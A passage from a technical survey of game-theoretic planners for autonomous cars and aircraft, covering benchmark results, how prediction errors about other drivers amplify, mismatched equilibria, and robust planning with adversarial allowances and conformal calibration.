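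The confidence value $c$ limits the effect of a wrong adjustment when a driver does not yield. BIBeR continually compares the car's observed motion with both the original and the adjusted forecast. If the original has been more accurate, $c$ falls and the rounds have less effect. With $c = 0.1$, the first round in the example would lower the probability of "keep speed" only to 77 per cent. In tests, this mechanism improved the scores for time to collision, especially in lane changes.

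The order of updates also affects performance. The planner updates the ego car first, so the other cars adapt to it. When Distelzweig and colleagues moved the ego car to the end, performance dropped significantly. The planner therefore benefits from the assumption that other cars will make room, much as the leader does in the two-car example. Performance was also worse with a joint predictor, which forecasts all the cars' paths together, apparently because its forecast fixes who yields before the ego car has chosen a path.

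### BIBeR in familiar and unfamiliar traffic

The non-interactive planner in the table below is the constant-velocity baseline from the first section. Distelzweig and colleagues also tested a version of BIBeR that first uses constant-velocity forecasts to filter the ego car's candidates. Each cell shows two scores out of 100, the first with learned traffic that imitates human drivers and the second with traffic that follows a simple car-following rule.

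| Scenes | Non-interactive | BIBeR | BIBeR with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes | 63.40 / 84.07 | 70.03 / 81.17 | 66.04 / 84.53 |
| Hard scenes | 75.01 / 80.75 | 75.72 / 79.57 | 76.25 / 83.00 |
| Random scenes | 89.50 / 92.54 | 86.50 / 90.92 | 90.22 / 93.01 |
| Large routine set | 88.53 / 92.72 | 87.36 / 89.79 | 89.57 / 92.75 |

Without the filter, BIBeR beat the non-interactive planner in only two of the eight comparisons, both with learned traffic. With rule-based traffic, it lost on every set of scenes, including the lane changes it is designed for. Its predictor learned from human driving, which differs from the driving of cars that follow a simple rule. BIBeR was therefore tested more broadly against unfamiliar opponents than the other two methods in this section, and the results show that its advantage depends on how closely the traffic resembles its training data.

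The filtered version beat the non-interactive planner in all eight comparisons, though usually by less than two points. A crude forecast can evidently compensate for some of the learned predictor's errors.

The safety results for lane changes with learned traffic are mixed. BIBeR scored 96.67 for avoiding collisions, against 93.33 for the non-interactive planner and 90.00 for the filtered version. With 30 scenes, each step between these scores corresponds to about one collision. The difference in time to collision is more convincing, with BIBeR scoring 86.67 and the other two 66.67 each. BIBeR made slightly less progress than the non-interactive planner and drove less comfortably, so its higher overall score in these scenes seems to come mainly from its time-to-collision score.

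### What the first round contributes

Distelzweig and colleagues measured the score and runtime after different numbers of rounds, using the random scenes with rule-based traffic.

| Rounds | Score | Runtime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.88 | 172 ms |
| 1 | 89.89 | 183 ms |
| 2 | 90.43 | 189 ms |
| 3 | 90.52 | 198 ms |
| 10 | 90.92 | 257 ms |

The first round provides 28 of the 29 points gained over ten rounds, but most of this gain probably has little to do with interaction. Before that round, all the ego car's candidates have equal weight, and the planner happens to choose a very cautious one. The ego car's own progress first counts in the first round, and the progress score rises from 47 to 87. The non-interactive planner scores 92.54 on the same scenes. A fairer test of the rounds would start from candidates already ranked by progress and comfort.

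The planner takes 172 ms with no rounds and about 8.5 ms more for each round added. The tested code therefore misses the usual target of ten plans a second (100 ms each) however few rounds it runs. Distelzweig and colleagues expect an efficient implementation in C or C++ to meet it. The sampling-based racing planner by Li and colleagues already comes close to that target.

The benchmark replans ten times a second, so the simulator must have paused until BIBeR finished planning. Its scores are therefore comparable to those from the drone races run with the clock paused. In real traffic, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 3.6 m during a 257 ms planning cycle, and the gap it planned to enter might already have closed.

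## How an error about the other player spreads through the plan

If an ordinary planner forecasts another car's motion wrongly, the error affects only the ego plan. A game-solving planner also predicts how the other player will react to the ego plan, so the error feeds back into the forecast and can grow. How much it grows depends on how strongly the players react to each other.

### A constant error in the two-car example

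The one-step example by Rabbani and colleagues is simple enough that we can trace an error around this whole loop. The calculation below uses their equations but does not appear in their paper.

Suppose the response map is off by a constant $e$:

$$v_2 = \frac{v_1 - 1}{2} + e.$$

Solving this together with the ego car's condition, $4v_1 - 2v_2 = 2$, gives

$$v_1 = \tfrac13 + \tfrac23 e, \qquad v_2 = -\tfrac13 + \tfrac43 e.$$

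An error of $e$ shifts the other car's predicted velocity by more than $e$, because the ego car reacts to the forecast. The ego car shifts by half as much as the forecast did, and the map then predicts that the other car will shift by half as much as the ego car. This adds a quarter of the error to the forecast, and each repetition adds a quarter of the previous addition, so the total shift is $e(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots) = \tfrac43 e$.

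With $e = -0.1$, the map predicts that the other car will drive away faster than it will. The ego car holds back to stop the gap from widening and plans for a gap of 0.733. If the other car best-responds to what the ego car actually does, the actual gap is 0.633. The planned gap is too large by exactly 0.1 because the map is wrong by 0.1 at every ego velocity. Without the error, the gap would have been 0.667, so the error shrinks the actual gap by only 0.033.

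In general, the error in the forecast grows by a factor of $1/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the product of the two best-response slopes. Each slope is $w/(2+w)$, where $w$ is the weight on the gap term, and the example uses $w = 2$. The table compares the example with a much stronger interaction. It also covers the case where the other car commits to its own correct equilibrium velocity instead of adapting.

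| | $w = 2$ | $w = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification, $1/(1-r)$ | 1.33 | 5.76 |
| Gap with no error | 0.667 | 0.524 |
| Planned gap, $e = -0.1$ | 0.733 | 0.576 |
| Real gap if the other car adapts | 0.633 | 0.476 |
| Real gap if the other car commits | 0.600 | 0.000 |
| Size of error that cuts the gap to 0.5, other car adapts | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Size of error that cuts the gap to 0.5, other car commits | 0.25 | 0.0045 |

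If the other car adapts, the amplification has little effect on the gap. Both cars' velocities change a lot, but they change together, and the planned and real gaps differ by $e$ at any weight. The tolerance still falls tenfold between the two columns, mostly because a stronger gap term pulls the cars closer together to begin with, leaving a margin of 0.024 above 0.5, down from 0.167.

If the other car commits, the full amplified error appears in the gap. At $w = 20$, the ego planner predicts a gap of 0.576, but the two cars finish in the same place. An error of 0.1 is a fifth of the gap the cars prefer. Errors of this relative size are plausible, since the racing surrogate's typical position error was a tenth of its safety distance. However, the factor of 5.76 does not apply to the racing cars, which interact through a constraint.

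The same $r$ is the fraction of the distance to the equilibrium that remains after each round of iterated best response. When the problem is close to linear, slow convergence is therefore a sign that the plan is sensitive to errors about the other player.

An error can also help the ego car. With $e = +0.1$, it drives at 0.4, the leader's answer from the first section. If the other car adapts, the ego car's cost falls from 0.306 to 0.300.

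### When each player solves its own version of the game

Real players commit to plans based on their own models, and those models differ. Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Game-to-Real Gap*, study what happens when every player solves its own version of the game, carries out its own part of the solution and has no chance to revise it. They have in mind cases such as a racing team that must settle on an overtaking policy before race day. Their measure is the cost a player actually incurs minus the cost it predicted:

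$$J_i(u^\circ) - J_i(u^{(i)}),$$

where $u^{(i)}$ is the outcome player $i$ expects and $u^\circ$ is the outcome when everyone follows a different expectation.

They work with quadratic games in which a matrix $P$ records how strongly each player reacts to each of the others. A separate term, which they call a shock, pushes each player in some direction whatever the others do, much as the goals do in the two-car example. They prove that for any disagreement about the shocks, however small, and any loss, however large, there is a game in which every player loses more than that amount. A similar result holds for disagreements about $P$.

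This is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof gets to choose the game. For a given game and a known $P$, Ferguson and colleagues bound the loss in proportion to the disagreement and to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}(I-P)^2},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value, a measure of how close the matrix is to having no inverse. With the two-car slopes in $P$, it equals $2/(2+w)$. Raising $w$ from 2 to 20 therefore multiplies this factor by 30, from 4 to 121. The bound covers the worst case, and the two-car costs contain an extra term in the other car's velocity, so 121 is not a forecast of that car's loss. But the danger comes from the same place as before, a loop in which each player passes on nearly all of what it receives.

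With more than two players, an error about a less influential player can do more harm than the same error about the most influential one. In a ten-player example, player 4 overestimates the shock to one other player by one unit. If that is player 5, the most central player by a standard measure, player 4's cost exceeds its prediction by 3.11. If it is the less central player 3, the excess is 3.78. A car in traffic may therefore need to predict a less influential driver's intentions more accurately than those of the driver with the most influence on everyone else. A player can also be worse off when it and a neighbour disagree about a third player.

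### Errors that build up over time

In a plan with many steps, an error can also build up from one step to the next. Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, give an example with a single number $x$ that two players want to bring to zero:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.05\,x_t + u^1_t + u^2_t.$$

Each player's cost function penalises that player's control effort and the final value of $x$. Without control, $x$ grows by 5 per cent a step. At the Nash equilibrium, it shrinks by only about 2 per cent a step for most of the horizon. Velasevic and colleagues conclude that small deviations can drastically change the cost, and use the example to motivate a more cautious controller.

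Solving their equations for a long horizon shows that each player's control removes only about 0.033 of $x$ per step. For $x$ to grow, player 2 has to lose about half of its control. This error is numerically small but is a large change in behaviour, comparable to a driver braking half as hard as predicted. If player 2 does nothing, $x$ is multiplied by 1.017 per step, and after 50 steps it is 2.3 times its starting value instead of 0.44 times.

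The margin is so thin because each player leaves part of the work to the other, which makes their combined effort weaker than that of one player alone. A single player with the same cost would bring the multiplier down to about 0.95. Two cars that share responsibility for avoiding a collision may also rely on each other in this way. The ego car's plan then depends on the other driver's contribution, even though the ego car could have avoided the collision alone.

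In another test, two players have three steps to bring $x$ from 1 to 0, and $x$ no longer grows on its own. Player 1 follows its Nash policy, while player 2 adds a constant random bias to its own. Player 1's cost would be about 0.09 without the bias, but over 100,000 samples with it, the median cost was 1.35 and the 95th percentile was 10.80. The bias was severe, though, with a standard deviation of 1, more than five times the largest input player 2 would apply at the equilibrium.

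### Sensitivity formulas for linear-quadratic games

The scalar example is a *linear-quadratic* game, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. For two-player games of this kind, Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2025), in *Optimal Modified Feedback Strategies in LQ Games under Control Imperfections*, derive how a deviation by one player spreads. Both players follow feedback rules from a Nash equilibrium, but player 2's actual control differs from its rule by $d_j$ at step $j$. The state at step $k$ then shifts by

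$$\Phi_{k,1} B_2 d_0 + \Phi_{k,2} B_2 d_1 + \dots + \Phi_{k,k} B_2 d_{k-1}.$$

The matrix $B_2$ converts player 2's control into motion, and $\Phi_{k,j+1}$ is the share of a disturbance from step $j$ that remains at step $k$ while both players keep correcting for it. In the scalar game, $\Phi$ is a power of 0.98, so a single deviation still has about 36 per cent of its effect 50 steps later. If the same deviation repeats at every step, the total effect builds up towards $1/(1-0.98)$, or 50 times the size of one deviation. This is the same kind of sum as in the two-car example, but over time steps instead of trips round the loop.

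For small deviations, player 1's cost changes by approximately

$$2\,x_0^\top \left(\Lambda_0 B_2 d_0 + \Lambda_1 B_2 d_1 + \dots + \Lambda_{N-1} B_2 d_{N-1}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of steps, $x_0$ is the starting state and $\Lambda_j$ adds up the effects of a deviation at step $j$ on everything later that player 1 pays for. This estimate is proportional to the deviation, so halving the deviation only halves the damage, and reversing its direction turns a loss into a gain.

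A player's own small errors raise its cost much less than the other player's do. At an equilibrium, each player's cost is flat with respect to its own plan but usually not with respect to the other's. In the two-car example, if the ego car misses its planned velocity by 0.01, its cost rises by 0.0002. If the other car drives away 0.01 faster than planned, the ego car's cost rises by 0.0034, about 17 times as much. The ego car therefore gains more from predicting the other car more precisely than from tracking its own plan better.

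Rabbani and colleagues also simulated two carts joined by a spring and damper, each driven by one player. Both players' objectives were known, but player 2's motor followed its commands with a lag, which raised player 1's cost by 51 per cent, from 325 to 492. The lag had a time constant of 0.8 s and the whole run lasted 0.6 s, so the deviation was large and the test gives little evidence of how accurate the formula is for small deviations. When player 1 could measure the mismatch and correct for it, its cost fell to 440, but player 2's rose from 492 to 556, and their combined cost rose slightly. Knowing the other player's objective did not prevent these increases, because the error was in how player 2 carried out its plan.

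### How wrong the costs can be before the equilibrium changes

An engineer may prefer a guarantee that a plan remains valid under any error up to a certain size. Liu, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, provide one for games in which each driver chooses from a finite list of manoeuvres. The *robustness margin* of an equilibrium is the largest cost error under which it is still an equilibrium of the true game, even if every driver's cost for every combination of manoeuvres is wrong by up to that amount.

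Let $\hat J_i$ be the costs in the ego planner's model and $a^*$ the equilibrium it has computed. The theorem states that the margin is

$$\mu = \frac12\, \min_i\, \min_{b_i \neq a_i^*} \left[\hat J_i(b_i, a_{-i}^*) - \hat J_i(a^*)\right].$$

The margin is half the smallest loss any driver would incur by switching alone to another manoeuvre. The planner halves the loss because an error can count against the equilibrium twice, by making the planned manoeuvre look better than it is and the alternative look worse. If the error exceeds the margin, the same inequality shows that no driver can gain more than twice the excess by switching.

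Liu, Tseng and colleagues give an example with three cars in one lane of a two-lane road, where a fast car is catching up with a slow one. Changing lanes has a cost of 1, and the collision penalty is larger. The game has two equilibria, each with a margin of 0.5. In one the fast car changes lanes, and in the other the slow car does. They replaced the game with the nearest potential game, which is easier to solve, and this changed the costs by at most 0.125. That change was small enough, given the margins, to guarantee that both equilibria would remain in the potential game, and both did.

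That error was known exactly because the planner had introduced it. For a human driver's preferences, the margin gives the largest error the planner can tolerate but does not measure the actual error. The margin is also in units of cost, so it does not convert directly to a distance between cars.

A longer list of manoeuvres shrinks the margin. In the two-car example, if the cars choose from velocities spaced $h$ apart and the equilibrium is on the list, the smallest loss from switching is $2h^2$ and the margin is $h^2$. With a continuous choice of velocity, the margin is zero, even though a small cost error moves the equilibrium only slightly. The theorem is therefore useful for choices such as "yield or go" but is little help in deciding exactly how hard to brake. Liu, Tseng and colleagues make a similar point and compare it to how human drivers predict whether someone will let them in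 rather than that person's exact acceleration.

The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium the other driver expects. In the lane-change example, suppose each car follows the equilibrium in which it changes lanes itself. Both then move over, and the fast car is still behind the slow one. If each expects the other to move, both stay where they are. Both equilibria have the same margin, and both drivers know all the costs exactly.

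### Right objectives, different equilibria

This error can occur even at the highest level of access. A solver given every player's objective still returns only one equilibrium, and another driver's solver, or judgement, may arrive at a different one. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) notes that the equilibrium a solver reaches, and with it the passing order, depends on the starting guess as well as the parameters. Two cars with identical software could therefore plan different passing orders just because they started from different previous plans. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) shows such a mismatch in a chase, where the pursuer computes an equilibrium in which the evader turns right at the boundary, while the evader computes one in which it turns left.

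Engle and colleagues tested the effect of such a mismatch by giving simulated robots plans from different equilibria of the same game. The robots collided in most cases. Almost all the scenarios still ended in a collision when every robot re-solved the game at each step from the others' latest positions. The exceptions had simple geometry, such as cars that started far apart on a track.

This is probably because each robot in that test chose the equilibrium that was best for itself at every step, so new observations corrected the positions but not the disagreement. The result comes from an appendix that gives no counts. Engle and colleagues also suggest that mismatched equilibria could explain accidents in which a driver misjudges another's path or speed. Such accidents made up at least 13 per cent of US accidents in one report, but a driver who simply misjudges a distance would count too,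 so the figure is weak support for the idea.

A robot can instead infer which equilibrium the others are following. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, simulated a robot and two people crossing an open space, with everyone's goals and costs known. They found eight kinds of local equilibrium. In two, all three players circle round each other, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and these had the lowest costs for everyone. In the other six, the players cross one after another, with a different order in each.

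The robot first solves the game from 50 random guesses to get a set of candidate equilibria. After each observation, it updates every candidate and gives more weight to those that predicted the others' movement well. It merges candidates that have become the same, then plays its own part in the most probable one. This resembles the Bayesian inference of a driver's goal described earlier, except that the robot infers the equilibrium.

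Peters and colleagues first tested the predictions alone, with the robot only watching. Over 100 simulations, it predicted the players' paths much better than a planner that assumed a random equilibrium. The improvement came in the middle of the ten-second forecast, when the players pass each other. Both planners predicted the start and end easily because they had everyone's position and goal. In another 100 simulations, the robot took part, and inference lowered all three players' costs. The robot's own gain was larger with five players, because a random guess is less likely to match what four other players are doing.

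No human subjects took part, and the simulated people followed an equilibrium of the same game the robot was solving. The robot cannot infer an equilibrium that none of its random guesses leads to. The comparison measured cost, with collision avoidance as a penalty, so it does not give a collision rate.

With three players, updating one candidate took just under 2 ms, so all 50 updates fit roughly within the 0.1 s time step. Initially finding each candidate took about 50 ms, or 2.5 s for all 50 on a single thread. With five players and 150 candidates, a planning step took 3.2 s on average and 19.7 s when every candidate needed updating. The candidates do not depend on one another, so updating them in parallel would cut these times.

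The method also assumes that the people have already agreed on an equilibrium and that the robot should fit in with it. This is sensible for one robot in a crowd, but if two such robots met, each could switch to the other's equilibrium at the same moment. They would still disagree, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side.

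## Planners that allow for a bounded departure from the model

A planner that cannot remove its errors about the other player can allow for them when choosing what to do. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) proposed a way to do this in one-shot games. Each player assumes that the others may depart from their expected behaviour by up to a set distance, and makes the choice that gives the best result in the worst such case. A distance of zero gives the Nash equilibrium, and an unlimited distance gives a security strategy, the safest choice for a player who assumes nothing about the others. In between, each player has a guaranteed minimum payoff as long as the others stay within the set distance.

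In September 2026, Qin and colleagues applied the idea to the paths of small aircraft, whose pilots and control systems follow their plans only approximately. The set distance limits how far an imagined adversary can alter the other aircraft's controls.

The one-step game with two cars shows the effect. Each car prefers a gap of 0.5, and the Nash gap of 0.667 is too wide. Suppose each car allows for an error of up to $\epsilon$ in the other's velocity. The worst case for the ego car is that the other drives away faster than planned, so its gap term becomes $(v_1 - v_2 - \tfrac12 + \epsilon)^2$. For $\epsilon$ up to 1/4, the equilibrium is then

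$$v_1 = \frac{1-\epsilon}{3}, \qquad v_2 = -\frac{1-\epsilon}{3}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the cars drive at 0.3 and −0.3. If the other car drives away 0.1 faster than planned, the ego car's cost is 0.330, compared with 0.349 under the Nash plan.

### The adversary's problem

Qin and colleagues give every aircraft the same linear dynamics, $x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k$. For each time step $H$, the adversary tries to bring the other aircraft as close as possible to the ego aircraft:

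$$\min_{\delta u}\ \|z_H + \delta z_H\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \|\delta u_k\|^2 \le \epsilon^2.$$

Here $z_H$ is the planned relative position at step $H$, $\delta u$ is the change in the other aircraft's controls, and $\delta z_H$ is the resulting change in relative position. The adversary solves a separate problem for every step, so it can aim for one point at step 5 and a very different one at step 6, which no real aircraft could do. This makes the planner more cautious, which Qin and colleagues accept because a collision at any step is catastrophic.

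With linear dynamics, $\delta z_H = M_H\, \delta u$, where $M_H = [A^{H-1}B, \dots, AB, B]$. If $\lambda$ is the multiplier on the budget, the adversary's best move is

$$\delta z_H = -M_H M_H^\top \left(M_H M_H^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1} z_H.$$

The only unknown is the number $\lambda$, which Newton's method finds quickly. Because $M_H M_H^\top$ depends only on the dynamics, the planner can factor it in advance. If the budget is large enough for the adversary to reach the ego aircraft, $\lambda$ is zero.

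The answer is even simpler in the tests by Qin and colleagues, where the control is the aircraft's velocity and a step lasts 0.1 time units. The adversary spreads its budget evenly over the steps and flies straight at the ego aircraft. This moves the adversary by up to $0.1\,\epsilon\sqrt{H}$ over $H$ steps. With their budget of 2, that is 0.2 after one step, 0.63 after ten and 0.89 after twenty. The allowance therefore acts as a growing safety circle around the other aircraft.

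The game remains a potential game even with an adversary for every pair of aircraft at every time step. The cost of being close depends only on the distance between two aircraft, and both have the same dynamics and budget, so the worst-case distance is the same for both. An equilibrium can therefore be found with one optimization over everyone's private costs plus a single worst-case term for each pair at each step. The proof fails if one aircraft is more cautious than the other, though Qin and colleagues suspect that a weaker kind of potential game covers some of those cases.

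### Tests with two to eight aircraft

They compared the robust plan with the Nash plan and with a simpler remedy, which raises the weight on the distance cost from 2 to 5. The table gives median solve times for 20-step plans.

| Scene | Nash plan | Robust plan | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, head-on | 0.045 s | 0.064 s (1.41×) | 0.040 s (0.89×) |
| Two aircraft, parallel | 0.012 s | 0.024 s (2.01×) | 0.014 s (1.17×) |
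| Four aircraft, crossing | 0.095 s | 0.190 s (1.99×) | 0.099 s (1.04×) |
| Eight aircraft, swapping places on a circle | 1.356 s | 1.973 s (1.45×) | 2.125 s (1.57×) |

The robust runtimes include the time taken to solve the ordinary game first, which provides a starting guess. Qin and colleagues report no percentiles, so it is unknown how long the slowest runs take.

They also measured the area between each new path and the Nash path. For the robust plan, this area was 0.252 in the head-on scene and 0.109 in the parallel scene, where the aircraft fly 2 units apart. For the larger weight, it was 0.516 and 0.449. The robust plan therefore changed the path 2.3 times as much in the head-on scene, where a collision was likely, as in the parallel one, while the larger weight changed it by similar amounts in both.

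The difference arises because the distance cost is logarithmic and therefore pushes two aircraft apart in proportion to $1/d$, where $d$ is the distance between them. An allowance of $r$ changes this to $1/(d-r)$, which strengthens the push by a factor of $d/(d-r)$. At step ten, this factor is 2.7 for aircraft 1 unit apart and 1.5 for aircraft 2 units apart. The larger weight strengthens the push by a factor of 2.5 at any distance.

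The comparison is slightly biased against the larger weight, because a weight of 5 changed the paths much more overall. If the changes shrank in proportion, a smaller weight that matched the robust plan's change of 0.252 in the head-on case would change the parallel path by about 0.22, still twice as much as the robust plan did.

The tests do not show that the robust plans prevent collisions, because every plan is open-loop and no simulated aircraft departs from its plan. Even a departure within the budget could cause a collision, because a small constant inside the logarithm limits the distance cost to about 37 per step. A plan may therefore cross the safety circle if going around it has a higher cost. The distance cost is also flat inside the circle, so the optimizer has no slope to follow out of it. Qin and colleagues suggest a modified cost that would enforce a minimum separation.

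A budget also does little about players who follow different equilibria, although it protects against an aircraft that follows the expected plan imprecisely. Suppose two aircraft meet head-on, and the other one swerves to the same side as the ego aircraft instead of the opposite side. It ends up where the ego aircraft is, so it has departed from the expected plan by the whole planned separation. If the ego plan stays outside the safety circle, that departure is larger than the budget.

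### A penalty in place of a budget

Velasevic and colleagues (April 2026) extended the idea to players who observe the state and respond to it. Their adversary has no fixed budget but pays for each departure. Player $i$ minimizes

$$\max_{d}\ \Big[ J_i(u_i, d) - m \sum_t \|d_t - u_{-i,t}\|^2 \Big],$$

where $u_{-i}$ is what the other players' policies prescribe and $d$ is what the adversary does instead. A very large $m$ gives the Nash equilibrium, and a smaller $m$ makes the player more cautious. With linear dynamics and quadratic costs, each player's policy is a linear feedback rule. The planner computes the rules backwards from the last step, using coupled Riccati equations that treat the adversaries as extra players.

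In the two-car example, the adversary's departure is $g/(m-1)$, where $g$ is the amount by which the gap exceeds 0.5. With $m = 2$, the departure is 0.1, and the plan is the same as with a budget of 0.1. If $m$ is 1 or less, the adversary's gain from departing is at least as large as its penalty, and the worst-case cost is infinite. Velasevic and colleagues find a similar threshold in their game.

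The extended version, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (November 2026), adds a second penalty, $s$, on the size of the adversary's control itself. If $s$ is large enough, the cost stays finite even as $m$ falls to zero. In that limit, the player ignores the others' policies and prepares for the worst disturbance, as in the standard method of H-infinity control. When $m$ is positive and finite, the adversary's control with the smallest total penalty is $m/(s+m)$ times the control that the other player's policy prescribes.

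An adversary that is penalised for departing from the model does so only if it gains by it, unlike an adversary with a budget. The November paper includes a simulated platoon of four vehicles whose followers want a gap of at least 20. When they start 5 apart, cautious followers ($m = 160$) settle at gaps above 20, while less cautious ones ($m = 1000$) approach 20 from below. When they start 20 apart, both values of $m$ give identical plans. Closing the gap slightly barely worsens the follower's objective at first, so the adversary has no reason to do it. The followers therefore make no allowance for the vehicle ahead braking, which is when they would need one. They could not be made much more cautious, because the problem is well posed only for $m$ above about 154.

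### What the extra caution costs

The effect can be strong. In the scalar game from the previous section, where two players bring $x$ to zero, the factor that multiplies $x$ at each step falls from 0.98 to 0.464 when player 1 plans with $m = 1.2$ and player 2 takes no precautions.

Solving the equations for a long horizon gives player 1 a control that removes about 0.586 of $x$ per step, up from 0.033, while player 2 does almost nothing until near the end. Even if player 2 pushed $x$ away from zero by half its value at every step, $x$ would still shrink. But player 1's cost, starting from $x = 1$, rises from about 0.03 to 0.44. If player 1 instead assumed that player 2 would do nothing, its cost would be only 0.10.

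Velasevic and colleagues also tested the robust policy in the three-step game against an opponent with a random bias. The 95th percentile of player 1's cost fell from 10.80 to 8.12 and the median from 1.35 to 1.26. The robust policy did worse in the mildest cases, where the 5th percentile rose from 0.04 to 0.32.

The November paper gives similar results for a network in which a central player has four neighbours. Robust control raised the central player's cost from 2.45 to 4.51 when everyone behaved as expected, but lowered it from 19.70 to 9.18 when two neighbours followed the adversary's policy. With these numbers, robust control has the lower average cost if two neighbours follow that policy in more than about one run in six.

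### When caution lowers everyone's cost

Robustness can also help when nobody departs from the plan. In the two-car example, an allowance of 0.1 lowers each car's cost from 0.306 to 0.300. At the Nash equilibrium, each car ignores the cost that a wide gap imposes on the other, so they end up too far apart. The allowance reduces the gap, and 0.1 happens to give the lowest combined cost. The benefit disappears at an allowance of 0.2, and beyond that both cars are worse off.

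In the three-step game and the network, the players' combined cost falls over part of the range of $m$, which the November paper calls a "free lunch". Each player does more in case the others do too little, and this brings the system closer to its target.

In a simulated market where four identical firms compete for market share, each firm's own return rises from 3.69 to 5.46 as $m$ falls from 0.4 to 0.05. In a second, where four identical firms choose how much to produce and the price falls with total output, each firm's return rises from 46.3 at $m = 5$ to 53.0 at $m = 2$, then drops to 48.5 at $m = 1$. The firms gain by investing less and restricting supply, presumably at their customers' expense. None of these gains comes from a test of collision avoidance, so they are weak evidence that cautious cars would also benefit each other.

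### An allowance that depends on the belief

A planner with a belief about the other player can guard against fewer motions as it learns. In *Deception Game*, a car approaches someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. A pedestrian can move across the road in either direction at up to 2 m/s, and a Segway rider in only one direction at up to 8 m/s. The car guards against every motion available to a type whose probability is at least 0.2. It stops guarding against a type if the probability falls below 0.2, and starts again if it rises back.

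The planner also predicts how its belief will change. Leaving out the car's goal, it calculates a safety value for each physical state $x$ and belief $b$:

$$V(x,b) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\ \max_{u_1}\ \min_{u_2 \in \hat U(x,b)} V(x', b') \Big\}.$$

Here $g(x)$ is the current safety margin, $\hat U(x,b)$ is the set of motions the car guards against, and $x'$ and $b'$ are the next state and belief. If the value is at least zero, the car can stay safe for any motion the person makes within that set. The worst-case person may act ambiguously to keep the car uncertain, and the car may move to force the person to reveal their type. In one simulation, the person alternated between typical pedestrian and Segway motions. The car turned left, the person responded with a motion only a pedestrian could make, and the car passed safely in front.

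The guarantee depends on the *inference hypothesis* that the person never makes a motion that only a set-aside type could make. The table gives results from 1,000 simulated trials of a simplified version that a computer can solve almost exactly. In the last column, the person could act as a type that the car gave a probability as low as 0.05.

| Planner | Failures, hypothesis holds | Mean time | Failures, hypothesis broken |
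|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable type only | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% |
| Contingency, drops unlikely types | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% |
| All types, no learning | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% |

When the hypothesis held, the method was as safe as guarding against everything and nearly as fast as the most optimistic planner. When the hypothesis did not hold, the method failed in 3.3 per cent of trials because the car set aside the person's true type too soon, even though that type was always on its list.

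The full version has nine possible goals for the person and is too large to solve exactly, so neural networks approximate the solution. The belief-based planner failed in 5.7 per cent of trials against an adversary that respected the hypothesis and in 36.4 per cent against one that did not. A planner that guarded against all types failed in 22.3 per cent of trials against the first adversary and 8.1 per cent against the second, but it left the task unfinished in about 84 per cent of trials against each. The 36.4 per cent figure applies to a deliberately deceptive opponent. Against a person who headed for a goal with some random error, the belief-based planner failed in only 0.5 per cent of trials.

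A follow-up, *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026), measured how many failures came from wrong inference. Inference failed in 475 of 20,000 simulated runs against a fixed adversary, and 338 of those 475 runs were unsafe (71 per cent), compared with 100 of the other 19,525 (0.5 per cent). Hu then trained a classifier to reject starting situations in which inference was likely to fail. It rejected about 5 per cent of all starts, and the number of unsafe runs fell from 438 to 107 in another 20,000 runs. This raised the safety rate that Hu could certify from 97.34 to 99.21 per cent. For rejected starts, the car needs a more cautious planner or a human driver. The certificate covers only the opponent policy used in the runs.

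### Choosing the size of the allowance

Qin and colleagues set their budget at 2 without explaining how to choose it. In the head-on scene, an aircraft has to average a speed of about 1, and the budget allows a speed error of 0.45 at each of the twenty steps. The penalty $m$ is harder to interpret because it is not in units of distance or speed. An engineer could compute the departure that a given $m$ produces and adjust $m$ until that departure matches a measured error.

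*Deception Game* leaves the probability threshold to the designer and suggests testing the inference on a large data set to find a suitable value. In one example, a neural network trained on recorded traffic predicts the other car's motion, and the planner allows for errors within bounds of ±2 m/s² in acceleration and ±0.1 rad in steering, which were also chosen by hand.

A learned response map has measured errors, which seem a natural source for the budget. The racing surrogate of Rabbani and colleagues predicts controls, and the budget of Qin and colleagues limits departures in controls, so the two are well matched. Over a ten-step plan, the surrogate's typical validation errors correspond to budgets of about 0.49 m/s² in acceleration and 0.23 rad in steering.

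Many responses would exceed a budget based on the typical error, though. *Conformal prediction* sets the budget at a high percentile of the error instead. The engineer computes the total error for each held-out example and takes, say, the 95th percentile, which is about the 5,140th smallest total for the surrogate's roughly 5,400 validation samples. A new response then stays within the budget with at least 95 per cent probability, provided it comes from the same distribution as the held-out examples.

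That condition fails when the other player reacts to the ego car. A new allowance changes the ego plan, which changes the other player's behaviour and therefore the prediction errors. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an *endogenous distribution shift* and reports that repeated recalibration raised success rates by up to 9.6 per cent over other conformal methods.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, show that a fixed allowance can fail badly. They simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, and deliberately used a predictor that ignores this reaction. The pedestrian was supposed to stay within the allowed distance of the predicted path in 90 per cent of runs, but almost never did when the allowance was about 0.54, a value based on old data. Going beyond the allowance did not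 necessarily mean a collision, since the pedestrian was moving away from the car.

Their remedy is to recalibrate in rounds and add a term for the change of plan:

$$r_{\text{new}} = q + \beta\, \|\pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}}\|.$$

Here $q$ is the error percentile measured under the old plan $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and $\beta$ limits how strongly the other player reacts to a change in the ego car's controls. In the pedestrian test, the allowance settled at about 0.78 and the 90 per cent target held throughout.

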